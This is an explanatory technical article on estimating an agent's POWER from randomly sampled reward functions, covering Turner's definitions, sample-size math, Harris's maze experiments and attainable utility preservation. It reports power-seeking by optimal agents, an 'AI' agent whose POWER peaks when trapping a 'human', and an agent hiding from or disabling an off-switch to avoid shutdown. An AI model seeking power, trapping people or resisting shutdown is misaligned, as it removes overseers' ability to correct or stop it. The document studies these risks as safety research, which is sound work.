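# Estimating an AI agent's power from randomly sampled reward functions

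## Power as average optimal value, and the estimate from random rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns to choose actions that earn it reward. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and the reward function, the rule that sets this number, represents the agent's goal. An agent has power when it could do well at many different goals from its current situation. Money gives people this kind of power because it helps with most of what they might want, and physical restraint takes that power away. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) averages the best result an agent could achieve over a distribution of reward functions, and calls a rescaled version of that average POWER. Researchers can rarely compute the exact average outside small environments,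 so they draw some reward functions at random, find or learn how well the agent could do on each, and take the mean.

Such a number can be used to notice when an agent is gathering power. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had all suggested that highly intelligent agents would tend to do this whatever their final goals, and testing that idea requires a definition of power. The number can also be used to prevent lasting damage when designers have got the goal wrong. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot whose designers can correct a faulty reward function after the first mishap, but too late if the robot has already broken expensive equipment. Nobody can list every such mishap in advance, but a measure of how well the agent can still pursue goals in general would fall if the robot spilt paint, which hinders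 every goal that needs a clean floor, or broke machinery, which hinders every goal that needs what the machinery makes.

### Value under a single goal

Suppose a visitor has a free day in a town with a station and a museum, a short walk apart. Each place is a state. At every step the visitor has two actions, staying put or walking to the other place. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "go to the museum and stay there". If the visitor cares only about the museum, the reward function gives 1 for each step there and 0 for each step at the station.

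Reward is multiplied by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so later reward counts for less. With γ = 0.9, a visitor already in the museum can collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. From the station, the best policy earns nothing now and the same stream one step late, for a total of 9. These totals are examples of the optimal value V(s, R), the largest expected discounted reward obtainable from state s under reward function R. We take the expectation because actions can have chance outcomes. Work on side effects often calls this quantity attainable utility.

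A Q-function gives a value to an action as well as a state. The optimal Q-function assumes that the agent takes the action once and follows the best policy afterwards:

Q(s, a, R) = R(s) + γ × (expected optimal value of the next state).

For the museum-lover at the station, walking has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, while staying has 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The gap of 0.9 is the value lost by waiting one step. The optimal value of a state is the largest Q-value available there.

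### Averaging over goals

The critical review *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), presents optimal value under a known reward function as a first pass at defining power. It cannot be the last, because it depends on the goal. The station is worth 9 to the museum-lover and 10 to a trainspotter. Turner and colleagues therefore take a probability distribution D over reward functions and define the average optimal value of a state as

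average optimal value of s = E[V(s, R)], with R drawn from D.

The simplest choice of D draws a reward for each state independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The visitor at the station then receives 1/2 on average for the present step. From the next step on, the best policy is to stay in whichever place has the higher reward, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3. With γ = 0.9, the average optimal value is 1/2 + 9 × 2/3 = 6.5. If the visitor is instead in a waiting room whose door has jammed for good, the only option is to stay there, and the average optimal value is 10 × 1/2 = 5.

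The ordering is right, but Turner and colleagues find two faults in the quantity as a measure of power. It includes the reward of the state the agent is already in, over which the agent has no control. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1: the jammed waiting room goes from 5 at γ = 0.9 to 50 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.999, although the visitor has no more freedom than before. Their definition repairs both:

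POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, R) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward from the next step onwards. Each remaining term has at least one factor of γ, so dividing by γ removes the one-step delay. The weights on future rewards are then 1, γ, γ² and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ gives a weighted average of reward per step. POWER therefore has the same units as reward and cannot exceed the largest possible reward. For the station it is (0.1/0.9) × (6.5 − 0.5) = 2/3, and for the jammed waiting room it is (0.1/0.9) × (5 − 0.5) = 1/2. In these two cases the result no longer depends on γ.

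POWER does depend on γ when the timing of rewards matters. If a viewpoint replaces the museum, and the visitor can reach it only by a tram that comes straight back, a high reward there is available at most every other step. POWER at the station then becomes (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. Turner and colleagues calculate the same three values on an abstract graph.

They also prove that POWER has an equivalent form:

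POWER(s) = E[the largest, over actions, of (1 − γ) × the expected optimal value of the next state].

The definition takes the maximum inside the average, so the agent chooses its action after learning its goal. Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI who has run experiments with the measure, describes an agent that knows it will have some goal but does not yet know which, and asks where it should stand in the meantime. If the agent had to commit to one fixed policy before learning its goal, independent uniform rewards would give it 1/2 per step on average wherever it stood. The difference between 1/2 and the 2/3 at the station comes entirely from being able to choose later, and is the option value the definition is meant to measure.

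*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) objects that POWER mixes control with luck, because a state that gives high reward whatever the agent does has high POWER even though the agent controls nothing. The objection is correct for distributions that favour some states over others. If every goal in D gave the jammed waiting room a reward of 1, its POWER would be 1, the maximum when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting the present reward would not help, because the agent would keep receiving the same reward at later steps. The objection is weaker when rewards are independent and identically distributed across states. For such distributions, with continuous rewards between 0 and 1, Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), shows that no state's POWER falls below the average reward of a single state. The jammed room's POWER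 equals that minimum. Even so, a POWER of 1/2 can mean that the agent has no control, and POWER is easier to interpret as a comparison between states than as an amount.

Some definitions of power avoid the distribution over reward functions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a larger set of lotteries (sets of outcomes with their probabilities). This works when one set contains the other, but *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* points out that orderings of this kind leave many pairs incomparable and so supply no single score. A numerical score again depends on the distribution. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives an example in which an agent prefers one branch of a decision tree if all outcomes but one are equally good, and the other branch if only one outcome has any value.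 Empowerment, an older measure that needs no rewards, is the amount of information an agent's actions can carry into its future observations. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can bring about. It doesn't measure how much any of those possibilities is worth under a goal.

### The estimate and its three errors

To estimate POWER, a researcher draws n reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ independently from D, solves the world for each, and averages:

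estimated POWER(s) = (1/n) × Σᵢ ((1 − γ)/γ) × [V(s, Rᵢ) − Rᵢ(s)].

In the town with the museum, three draws might give the station and museum rewards of 0.2 and 0.9, then 0.6 and 0.5, then 0.7 and 0.1. For an agent starting at the station, each draw contributes the larger of its two rewards, so the estimate is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.7)/3, or about 0.73. The true value is about 0.67. Harris used the same method, with uniform rewards, on small grids and mazes, and Gladstone AI has since released POWERplay, an open-source toolchain for such estimates.

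The gap between 0.73 and 0.67 is sampling error, which comes from using a few reward functions instead of the whole distribution. It shrinks as n grows, and Turner bounds the chance of a large error for any given n.

Drawing more reward functions makes the estimate of POWER more precise, but it doesn't correct a badly chosen distribution D. Turner and colleagues give an extreme example: if D contains only one goal, which rewards being in an inescapable state, that state has the highest POWER of any state in the environment. A researcher who wants to know what an agent could still do for people has to check whether the goals in D resemble anything people might ask of it.

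The remaining error comes from the values. The formula uses the optimal value V(s, Rᵢ), but in a large environment the researcher has only a learned approximation, whose error depends heavily on the method. In a small world with known rules, value iteration nearly removes this error. The algorithm starts with a guess for every state and repeatedly replaces each guess with the best available sum of present reward and discounted next value. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows that every sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, fifty sweeps reduce an initial error of 10 to about 0.05. The guaranteed improvement is slower when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.996, it takes about 170 sweeps to guarantee that the error is halved.

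An agent that does not know the rules has to learn from experience. Q-learning keeps an estimate of each Q-value and, after every step, moves it towards the reward received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. With a table that has one entry for each state and action, it converges to the optimal Q-function, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate falls at a suitable pace. No real training run meets the first condition, so the result depends partly on how much the agent explored. Large environments also make tables impractical, so a neural network is used instead. Murphy warns that temporal-difference learning, the family to which Q-learning belongs, may then diverge, because each estimate is updated towards a target that the same network helped to produce. Some methods in this family also learn the value of the policy the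 agent is currently following, including its exploratory mistakes, and that value can be well below the optimal one.

Approximation errors may not average out over many reward functions. If the agent never found a certain door during training, its learned values may be too low for every goal behind it, and averaging over more of those goals would not remove the error.

### What the AUP penalty averages

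The main practical use of randomly drawn goals so far has a different formula. Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, is a training method that gives an agent its ordinary task and penalises it for changing how well it could do on a set of auxiliary reward functions. These are reward functions that serve only as a measuring instrument, and the agent never has to pursue them. Let R be the task reward, R₁, …, Rₙ the auxiliary reward functions, and ∅ the no-op, the action of doing nothing. In the form that Turner gives in his thesis, the agent trains on

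R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × (1/n) × Σᵢ |Q(s, a, Rᵢ) − Q(s, ∅, Rᵢ)|.

The coefficient λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Doing nothing incurs no penalty, since the two Q-values are then the same. Because the comparison is with the no-op at each step rather than with the start of the episode, the agent is also not penalized for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. The original version, in *Conservative Agency* by Turner and colleagues, divides the summed changes by the summed no-op values, so doubling every auxiliary reward does not change the penalty.

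AUP relies on the tendency of optimal values for different goals to rise and fall together. For example, going hiking makes it slower to reach the airport, whatever one wanted to do there, and time spent reading is time lost for woodworking. If optimal values do move together, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers should have given it. Otherwise, the penalty protects only the sampled goals.

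It is tempting to describe the penalty as an estimate of how much an action changes the agent's POWER. It is not one, because of the absolute value signs. Take two auxiliary goals, each with a value of 10 if the agent does nothing, and an action that raises one to 13 and lowers the other to 7. The changes are +3 and −3. Average value is 10 either way, so the mean change is zero, but the penalty before multiplying by λ is (3 + 3)/2 = 3. (In the original version it is 6/20, or 0.3.) Other actions with the same penalty can have quite different effects on the average:

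| Change on goal 1 | Change on goal 2 | Mean change | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| +3 | +3 | +3 | 3 |
| −3 | −3 | −3 | 3 |
| +5 | −1 | +2 | 3 |

Writing Δᵢ for the change on goal i, the general relation is

|(1/n) × Σᵢ Δᵢ| ≤ (1/n) × Σᵢ |Δᵢ|.

The two sides are equal exactly when all the non-zero changes have the same sign, as in the second and third rows. Turner proves the same inequality for a full distribution of reward functions, and shows that the penalty on a random sample estimates the right-hand side.

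Only the left-hand side is connected to POWER. Suppose reward depends only on the state and both actions have certain outcomes. The present reward is the same in both Q-values and cancels, so the mean change in Q is γ times the difference in average optimal value between the two next states. If D also gives those two states the same expected reward, their difference in POWER is the mean change multiplied by (1 − γ)/γ². Because of the inequality, a small penalty guarantees a small change in average value over the sampled goals, but a large penalty may come from a big gain in power, a big loss, or a change that makes some goals easier and others harder.

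Counting reshuffles makes sense for a method meant to restrain an agent, because the designers do not know which goal is the right one. If the method penalized only the net change, the agent could ruin its ability to achieve the right goal and avoid the penalty by becoming better able to achieve another.

Penalising gains seems harder to justify than penalising losses, since we usually want an agent to get better at its task. Relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach, counts only losses. Turner and colleagues justify AUP's choice with the case of an agent that expects its operators to shut it down if it does nothing. Once switched off, it could achieve nothing on any auxiliary goal. If it hid in the factory, it would keep those abilities, so its attainable values would be higher than under the no-op. A penalty on losses alone would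 not discourage hiding, but a penalty on absolute change does, and it also discourages the agent from switching itself off when nobody has asked it to.

When learned Q-functions replace optimal ones, taking the absolute value can also penalize the agent for estimation errors. The differences between Q-values can be tiny compared with the values themselves. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.996, a value can be as high as 250, but Turner shows that the average absolute difference is below 1 when the agent can get from either resulting state to the other in a single step. A one per cent error in a value of 200 is 2, more than twice that difference. Only errors common to both Q-values cancel in the subtraction. If an action changes nothing and the learned differences are +2 and −2, the mean change is correctly zero, but the penalty is 2. Adding more auxiliary goals with similar errors would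 leave the penalty at about 2.

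## Small worlds with exact answers: how many random rewards are enough

The number of reward functions a researcher needs to sample depends on what the estimate is for. Twenty can be enough to rank two very different states, but even a sample of a hundred will miss a loss that affects one goal in a hundred more than a third of the time. Small worlds are useful for working out how many samples are enough, because we can calculate POWER exactly in them and compare the estimate with it.

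### Ranking two states

Take the jammed waiting room and the station again. The waiting room is a dead end, and the station gives the visitor two lasting options, meaning states where an agent can stay for good. Their POWER under independent uniform rewards, 1/2 and 2/3, is in both cases an expected maximum. An agent that can reach any of k lasting options in one step goes to the one with the highest reward and stays there, so each sampled reward function contributes the largest of k uniform draws. The largest draw is below x only when all k of them are, which has probability xᵏ. Its expected value is therefore

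∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1),

which gives 1/2 for k = 1 and 2/3 for k = 2.

*Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019) shows that these maxima also set the bounds on POWER. POWER is lowest exactly when the agent has only one possible future. For a world of a given size, it is highest when the agent can move to every state in one step and stay there. With uniform rewards, POWER in a world of N states therefore lies between 1/2 and N/(N + 1).

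Neither Turner nor Harris works out how many sampled rewards it takes to tell such states apart. The sample sizes and detection rates below are newly calculated from the definition of POWER.

One sampled reward function assigns a reward to each of the waiting room, the station and the museum. It ranks the station above the waiting room unless the waiting room has the highest reward of the three, so the ranking is correct with probability 2/3. Averaging over more reward functions improves on this slowly at first. The larger of two uniform draws has variance 1/18 and a single uniform draw has variance 1/12, so the difference between the two states has variance 5/36 and a standard deviation of about 0.373. That is more than twice the gap of 1/6 we are trying to detect. With n sampled reward functions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.373/√n.

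| Sampled rewards | Standard error of the difference | Gap in standard errors | Chance of the right ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.45 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.167 | 1 | about 84% |
| 20 | 0.083 | 2 | about 98% |
| 45 | 0.056 | 3 | about 99.9% |

The percentages for five or more draws rely on the normal approximation, which is already close for one draw.

The comparison is easier when the two states share options. Suppose the visitor is at the station and a landslide closes the walk to the museum. POWER again falls from 2/3 to 1/2, but the station's reward now counts both before and after the landslide, so no sampled reward function can make the closure look like an improvement. The standard deviation of the difference drops to 0.236, and eight draws are enough for the gap to equal two standard errors. This holds only if the researcher uses the same reward functions for both situations.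 With a fresh set for each, 20 draws are needed again.

Close contests need far more. Turner compares a state with two lasting options one step away to a state where the agent must first wait a step and then has three. The POWER of the state with the wait is

(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4,

and it exceeds 2/3 when γ is above 2/3. At γ = 0.9 the two values are 0.725 and 0.667, and if the options do not overlap, it takes about 100 draws to put the gap at two standard errors. At γ = 0.7 the values are 0.675 and 0.667, and it takes about 4,700. A researcher may not care about getting this one right, since the states differ by less than a hundredth of the reward range.

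At γ = 0.7, the state with the wait has the higher POWER, but it is the better state for only 48% of sampled goals. Its average advantage under those goals is slightly larger than its average disadvantage under the others. Turner and colleagues reported a related result in a later version of the work, where seeking POWER was a detour for most reward functions in one environment. They explain that POWER depends on the mean of optimal value, whereas the share of goals for which an action is best behaves more like a median. Estimating POWER therefore requires averaging optimal values across the sampled goals rather than counting the goals for which a state is better.

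### A guarantee for the estimate itself

Ranking needs only the sign of a difference. If a researcher wants to report the POWER of a state with a known margin of error, and knows nothing about how the values vary, Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee. For the average of n independent values between 0 and 1,

probability of an error of at least ε ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The values must first be normalised, as they are in the definition of POWER. For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, n must be at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 738.

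This formula does not depend on the size of the world, so estimating power at one state takes no more sampled rewards in a world of a million states than in a world of ten, although solving the larger world for each reward takes much more computation. If the margin has to hold for every state at once, the number of samples grows with the logarithm of the number of states, from about 1,425 for 31 states to about 2,100 for 961.

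These figures are higher than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which half the goals have a value of 0 and half have a value of 1, but the values at the station vary much less. Using their actual variance, about 86 draws give the same margin of 0.05. The bound is even looser for ranking. Applied directly to the difference between the station and the waiting room, it requires 216 draws to get the order right with 95% confidence, while the normal approximation requires 14.

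### Noticing that an option has gone

An action or event that only removes options, such as the landslide, cannot raise the optimal value for any goal. It lowers that value for some fraction f of goals and does not change it for the rest. The mean change in value and the AUP penalty (before multiplying by λ) are therefore equal in size.

A sample of n goals misses the loss entirely if none of them is among the fraction f. The probability that at least one of them registers it is

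1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Fraction of goals that lose value | Draws for 95% detection |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |

If a change harms a small fraction f of goals, it takes roughly 3/f random rewards to have a 95% chance that at least one of them is a harmed goal. Five rewards, which were enough in one set of gridworlds, reach that chance when the change harms about 45% of goals or more.

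With k equally reachable lasting options and independent uniform rewards, each option is the best one for a fraction 1/k of goals. Removing m options therefore removes the best one for a fraction f = m/k of goals. Five random rewards are almost always enough to detect the loss of half of a hundred options, but detecting the loss of one with about the same probability takes 299. Under another distribution of goals, removing the same options could give a quite different f.

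Small samples make the penalty erratic, though not too low on average. Suppose an agent breaks a machine that matters to one goal in a hundred, and its designers have drawn five auxiliary goals. About 95% of such sets contain no goal that needs the machine, so the agent can break it without penalty. In almost all the others, exactly one goal needs it, and the penalty is 20 times as high as it would be with a very large sample. An agent usually trains with one fixed set of auxiliary goals, so these errors do not average out during training.

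Detection in this sense also requires exact values, because any fall counts, however small. If a neural network estimates the values, the researcher has to distinguish a real fall from an error in the network, so the size of the fall matters.

### POWER saturates when there are many options

That size can be very small. POWER is k/(k + 1) for k equally reachable lasting options, so it rises quickly over the first few options and then hardly at all. Halving the number of options lowers it by k/((k + 1)(k + 2)), which is roughly 1/k when k is large.

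| Options before | Options after | POWER before | POWER after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.909 | 0.833 | 0.076 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.9990 | 0.9980 | 0.001 |

In every row, half of all goals lose their best option. If the values were exact, at least one of five sampled goals would show a loss with 97% probability. In the last row, however, the goals that lose anything lose only about 0.002 each, so sampling more goals does little for a researcher with learned values. At γ = 0.996, average optimal value is about 250, and losing 500 options lowers it by about 0.25. A one per cent error in the network's values is about 2.5, ten times that loss.

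The small number is correct for goals of this kind. Someone who rates a thousand restaurants independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 can expect the best one to score about 0.999, and the best of any five hundred to score about 0.998. The loss would be much larger for someone who wants only one particular restaurant, but independent uniform rewards almost never produce such a goal. The upper limit on rewards also matters. With exponentially distributed rewards, which have none, halving a large number of options would always lower the expected best score by about 0.69.

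POWER with uniform rewards therefore drops sharply when an agent goes from two options to one, but barely changes when the agent loses half of a very large set of options. This makes it a sensitive measure of confinement but a poor measure of gradual loss when the agent has many options.

### Maps of POWER in grids and mazes

Harris estimated POWER for an agent on a grid that can stay where it is or move one cell at a time in the four compass directions. The rewards were independent and uniform, and Harris solved the world for each reward function by value iteration, so almost all the error in the maps comes from sampling. Value iteration computes the values of all cells at once, so the cells share the same sampled reward functions and the easier comparison described above applies.

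The smallest world was an open 3 × 3 grid. Its centre has more POWER than its corners. An agent in the centre can move in four directions and reach any cell in at most two steps, while an agent in a corner may need four.

In a maze of 31 cells, how POWER varied across the cells depended on the discount rate γ. At γ = 0.01, where the agent gives almost no weight to rewards beyond its next step, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. Cells of the same kind had roughly equal POWER.

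We can check this pattern against exact values. As γ approaches 0, POWER approaches the expected largest reward among the cells the agent can occupy next, including its current one. A dead end has two such cells, a corridor three and a three-way junction four, so POWER should be close to 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 respectively. For cells with no neighbours in common, the gap between a junction and a dead end reaches two standard errors after about 19 draws, compared with 54 for a corridor and a dead end, and 103 for a junction and a corridor.

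As Harris raised γ from 0.01 to 0.99, the high POWER values moved from the scattered junctions to a few cells near the middle of the maze. Harris explains the change by comparing two junctions with the same number of exits. The agent needs at least ten steps to reach the bottom right of the maze from one junction, but it can reach any cell in seven steps or fewer from the other, which is more central. A short-sighted agent has no reason to prefer either junction, but for a far-sighted agent the distance to the best cell in the whole maze matters. The same thing happened on an irregular grid of 220 cells, where POWER depended mainly on local features at γ = 0.1 and on longer distances at γ = 0.99.

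The differences between cells at γ = 0.99 are small, however. An agent can always step to a neighbouring cell and then behave like an agent that started there. The detour costs it one step, and a step has a weight of 1 − γ in the normalised value. With uniform rewards, this means that neighbouring cells differ in POWER by at most (1 − γ)/2, or 0.005. For cells ten steps apart the limit is about 0.05. Turner gives the exact formula for a forced wait of ℓ steps, during which the agent has no choices:

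POWER at the start = (1 − γ^ℓ) × average reward + γ^ℓ × POWER at the end.

If an agent must wait ten steps before reaching a state with a POWER of 0.95, POWER at the start of the wait is still about 0.91 when γ = 0.99. When γ = 0.01, a single forced step lowers it almost to 0.5.

Harris scaled the colours in each frame of the animation to that frame's lowest and highest POWER. A spread of a few hundredths at γ = 0.99 therefore looks as large as the spread of about 0.13 between dead ends and junctions at γ = 0.01. The colours show which cells have more POWER for a given agent, but not how much more.

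A margin of 0.05 for each cell would be useless on a map like that, since it is as large as the differences between cells. Using the same sampled reward functions for every cell makes the comparison possible, because most of the error then moves all the estimates up or down together. Under any one reward function, the normalised values of two neighbouring cells differ by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. By Hoeffding's inequality, the 738 draws that are enough to estimate a single cell's POWER to within 0.05 are therefore enough to estimate the difference between two neighbours to within 0.001.

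In these grids, POWER increases with the planning horizon because the agent can stay in any cell, so a more patient agent can go to a good cell and remain there. Harris also states that this is always true, but POWER can fall as the horizon grows. In one of Turner's examples, an agent chooses between two states, then among three, and then ends up in the same place whatever it did. Its POWER is 2/3 when γ is close to 0 and 1/2 when γ is close to 1, since a patient agent gives most weight to the part of the future it cannot affect.

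### How many rewards the maze experiments used

Harris's posts do not state how many reward functions went into each map, and they report no convergence check. Plots of the sampled rewards at a single state contain a few hundred points, so each map may have used about that many functions. That would be plenty to distinguish junctions from dead ends, but it might not be enough to detect small differences between similar cells.

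Symmetries in a grid can be used to check the estimates without extra computation. Turner proves that two states have equal POWER if a symmetry of the world maps one onto the other. The four corners of an open 3 × 3 grid must therefore have the same POWER, and so must the four cells in the middle of its sides. Any difference between the corners in an estimated map is sampling error. In an irregular maze without such symmetries, a researcher can split the sampled rewards in half, draw a map from each half, and see whether the same cells have the highest estimated POWER in both.

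The number of samples matters more in the two-agent experiments, because these depend on finer differences. Harris calls one agent the human and the other the AI. The human first learns the best policy for each of its sampled goals while the AI moves at random. Harris then freezes those policies and lets the AI learn its best response to them. The human's POWER is the average value of its frozen policies when the AI acts on what it has learned, so it is no longer an average of optimal values.

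Each pair of positions is a state with its own random reward for each agent, so the 31-cell maze has 961 states. Harris gave the two agents unrelated goals and found that their POWER was negatively correlated across those states, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. On the 3 × 3 grid the correlation was about −0.5. The correlation was negative even though the agents could pass through each other and so could not block each other's way.

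Harris then forbade the agents to share a cell, which leaves 930 states. For short-sighted agents, the rule made the conflict milder, since both had more POWER apart than next to each other. For far-sighted agents, it made the conflict worse, and the AI's POWER was highest where it was about to trap the human in a dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as Harris raised γ.

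Sampling error probably doesn't explain the trap, because the states with unusual values are exactly those from which the AI can reach the mouth of the corridor in time. It could explain smaller effects. In one version of the 3 × 3 experiment, where both agents always had the same goal, the human's POWER was 0.9139 with the human in the centre and the AI in a corner, and 0.9206 with the positions swapped. Harris concludes from this gap of 0.0067 that the human benefits more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own. If the difference between the two states had a standard deviation of 0.1 across sampled goals, the experiment would need about 900 draws for the gap to equal two standard errors.

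Harris says the conclusions are grounded in "anecdotal examples rather than in a systematic investigation", and that the posts cover only a handful of the team's hundreds of experiments. The qualitative results for a single agent are still reliable because they agree with what the definition implies for dead ends, corridors and junctions. The two-agent correlations can't be checked against an exact answer, so they depend more on repeated experiments.

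POWERplay makes that repetition fairly easy. Gladstone AI released the toolchain with functions that reproduce every figure in the series and with example results, which bring the download to about 500 megabytes. Gladstone AI expects a graduate student with some Python experience to start reproducing the experiments within an hour. Running the two-agent maze again with a new set of random goals would show directly how much the correlations depend on the particular goals sampled.

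## Five gridworlds with uniformly random rewards

Turner and colleagues ran the first AUP experiments in five small gridworlds, posting the results in 2019 and publishing them in 2020. Their agents learned the value of each random goal from experience, and a penalty built from these values shaped their behaviour. The values for Harris's agents had instead come from the known rules of each grid. Five random rewards were enough to keep an agent from a damaging shortcut. Turner and colleagues took this as support for the idea that optimal values for different goals rise and fall together, but the result has a simpler explanation.

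### The tasks

According to the notes released with the code, *Attainable Utility Preservation*, no grid is larger than ten cells by ten, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. At each step the agent can move up, down, left or right, or do nothing.

| Task | What earns a reward of 1 | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Crate | Reaching the goal cell | Pushing a crate into a corner, where it stays for good |
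| Human | Reaching the goal cell | Bumping into a pacing human, who then vanishes from the grid |
| Off-switch | Reaching the goal cell | Disabling a switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps |
| Vase | Taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the wall | Putting the vase back on the belt |
| Pallet | Reaching the goal cell | Blocking a pallet on its way to a human |

The agent observes only the reward of 1 for completing the task. Turner and colleagues subtracted 2 for the side effect when they scored the behaviour, so an agent scores 1 if it completes the task without the side effect, 0 if it does nothing, and −1 if it completes the task with the side effect. In the off-switch task, the agent cannot reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best possible score is 0, for leaving the switch alone and letting the episode end.

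A Q-learner with no penalty wedges the crate, bumps into the human and disables the switch. It passes the vase and pallet tasks because its reward gives it no reason to put the vase back or stop the pallet. Those two tasks test whether adding a penalty introduces bad behaviour.

### Learning 30 random goals at once

For each trial, Turner and colleagues drew a new set of auxiliary reward functions, 30 by default. Each function gives every state a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state is the whole layout of the grid, including the positions of the objects, so the reward for standing in a cell with the crate to the left is independent of the reward for standing in the same cell with the crate to the right.

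The agent kept a table of Q-values for each auxiliary reward function and one more for the penalised task reward, and it updated all 31 tables after every step. It moved at random for the first 4,000 episodes. For the other 2,000, it explored 20% of the time and otherwise took the action with the highest penalised value. Turner and colleagues then tested the policy that always takes the highest-valued action and averaged the results over 50 trials. The discount rate γ was 0.996 and the penalty weight λ was 0.67.

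They also proved that the penalised Q-values converge under the usual conditions for Q-learning, but the experiments did not meet those conditions. Each table received at most 120,000 updates, from 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps, and the learning rate was fixed at 1, so every update overwrote the old entry. A learning rate of 1 works when an action always has the same result, but the tables still had to become accurate enough within the available episodes.

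### The normalising term

Auxiliary values have no natural size. With rewards between 0 and 1 they can reach 10 at γ = 0.9 and 250 at γ = 0.996, so a penalty based on raw differences would need a new λ whenever the designers changed γ. This is why the original version of AUP divides by the total value under the no-op:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Q(s, a, Rᵢ) − Q(s, ∅, Rᵢ)| / Σᵢ Q(s, ∅, Rᵢ).

The fraction is the change in auxiliary value divided by the auxiliary value of doing nothing. If two goals are each worth 200 under the no-op and an action lowers both to 190, the fraction is 20/400, or 0.05.

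Multiplying every auxiliary reward by the same number does not change the fraction, but adding a constant does. If every reward in the example were higher by 1, each value would rise by 250, and the same action would give 20/900, or about 0.02. The penalty would be less than half as large, although the agent's options would be the same. The designers can avoid this by dividing by the penalty of a mild reference action instead, an alternative that Turner and colleagues mention. Both parts of the fraction are then differences, so the added constant cancels.

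The normalising term also has a large effect on the price of finishing the task. Entering the goal cell ends the episode, and after that the agent can collect nothing on any auxiliary goal. Every auxiliary Q-value for that last move is zero, so each difference equals the whole no-op value:

Σᵢ |0 − Q(s, ∅, Rᵢ)| / Σᵢ Q(s, ∅, Rᵢ) = 1.

The agent receives a penalty of λ for reaching the goal, which leaves a reward of 1 − λ regardless of which random rewards the designers drew or how many. At the default weight, 0.33 of the original reward of 1 remains. When λ is above 1, the penalty exceeds the reward and the agent never enters the goal cell. This cut-off exists because the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, so designers could not treat λ = 1 as a safe upper limit in another environment.

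### Varying the weight, the discount rate and the number of rewards

Turner and colleagues varied each setting in turn. In the crate task, side effects appeared when λ was small. They suggest designers start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough.

A rough calculation shows how strong the penalty has to be for the agent to avoid the shortcut. Suppose the safe route takes two steps more than the shortcut. The agent then receives its 1 − λ two steps later, which reduces its discounted return by (1 − λ) × (1 − 0.996²), or about 0.0026 at λ = 0.67. Ignoring the small penalties for ordinary moves, the detour is worth taking at this λ if the shortcut changes the auxiliary values by 0.4% more than the safe route does. At λ = 0.1, the necessary difference is about 7%. The delay reduced the default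 agent's return only slightly because the discount rate was close to 1 and the penalty for finishing had already removed two thirds of its reward.

With uniformly random rewards, if an agent has k equally reachable lasting options, losing half of them lowers its average value by a fraction 1/(k + 2). That is about 2% for 50 options and 0.4% for 250. With more than 250 options, an action could destroy half of them and avoiding it would still not be worth a two-step detour at the default weight. Drawing more random rewards would not change this, but raising λ towards 1 would.

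Raising and lowering the discount rate γ both had an effect. When γ is low, auxiliary values depend mostly on the cells next to the agent, so each ordinary move changes them a lot. At the default weight, five moves that each change the values by 10% incur a total penalty of 0.335, slightly more than the 0.33 the agent receives for finishing, so it does best to stay where it is.

As γ approached 1, performance in the crate task fell again, with the best results at about 0.996. The definition of POWER does not explain this peak. Turner and colleagues attribute the fall to learning, because the closer γ is to 1, the more experience the agent needs before its auxiliary values are accurate. For example, if an agent can stay forever in a state with a reward of 1 and its table starts at zero, then after m updates the value of staying reaches a fraction 1 − γᵐ of its final value. Reaching 90% takes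 about 575 updates at γ = 0.996 and about 2,300 at γ = 0.999. The agent may visit some layouts of the crate too rarely to make that many updates. Its estimates for those layouts will then be too low for every goal, so the penalty will partly measure how often the agent has been there.

Five auxiliary rewards were enough for good behaviour, fewer than one might expect. In a 2020 forum post, *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner adds that small samples hurt performance most on the crate task, which has many more states than the simplest of the five tasks. The off-switch task has only about 19 states.

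### Do five rewards show that goals are correlated?

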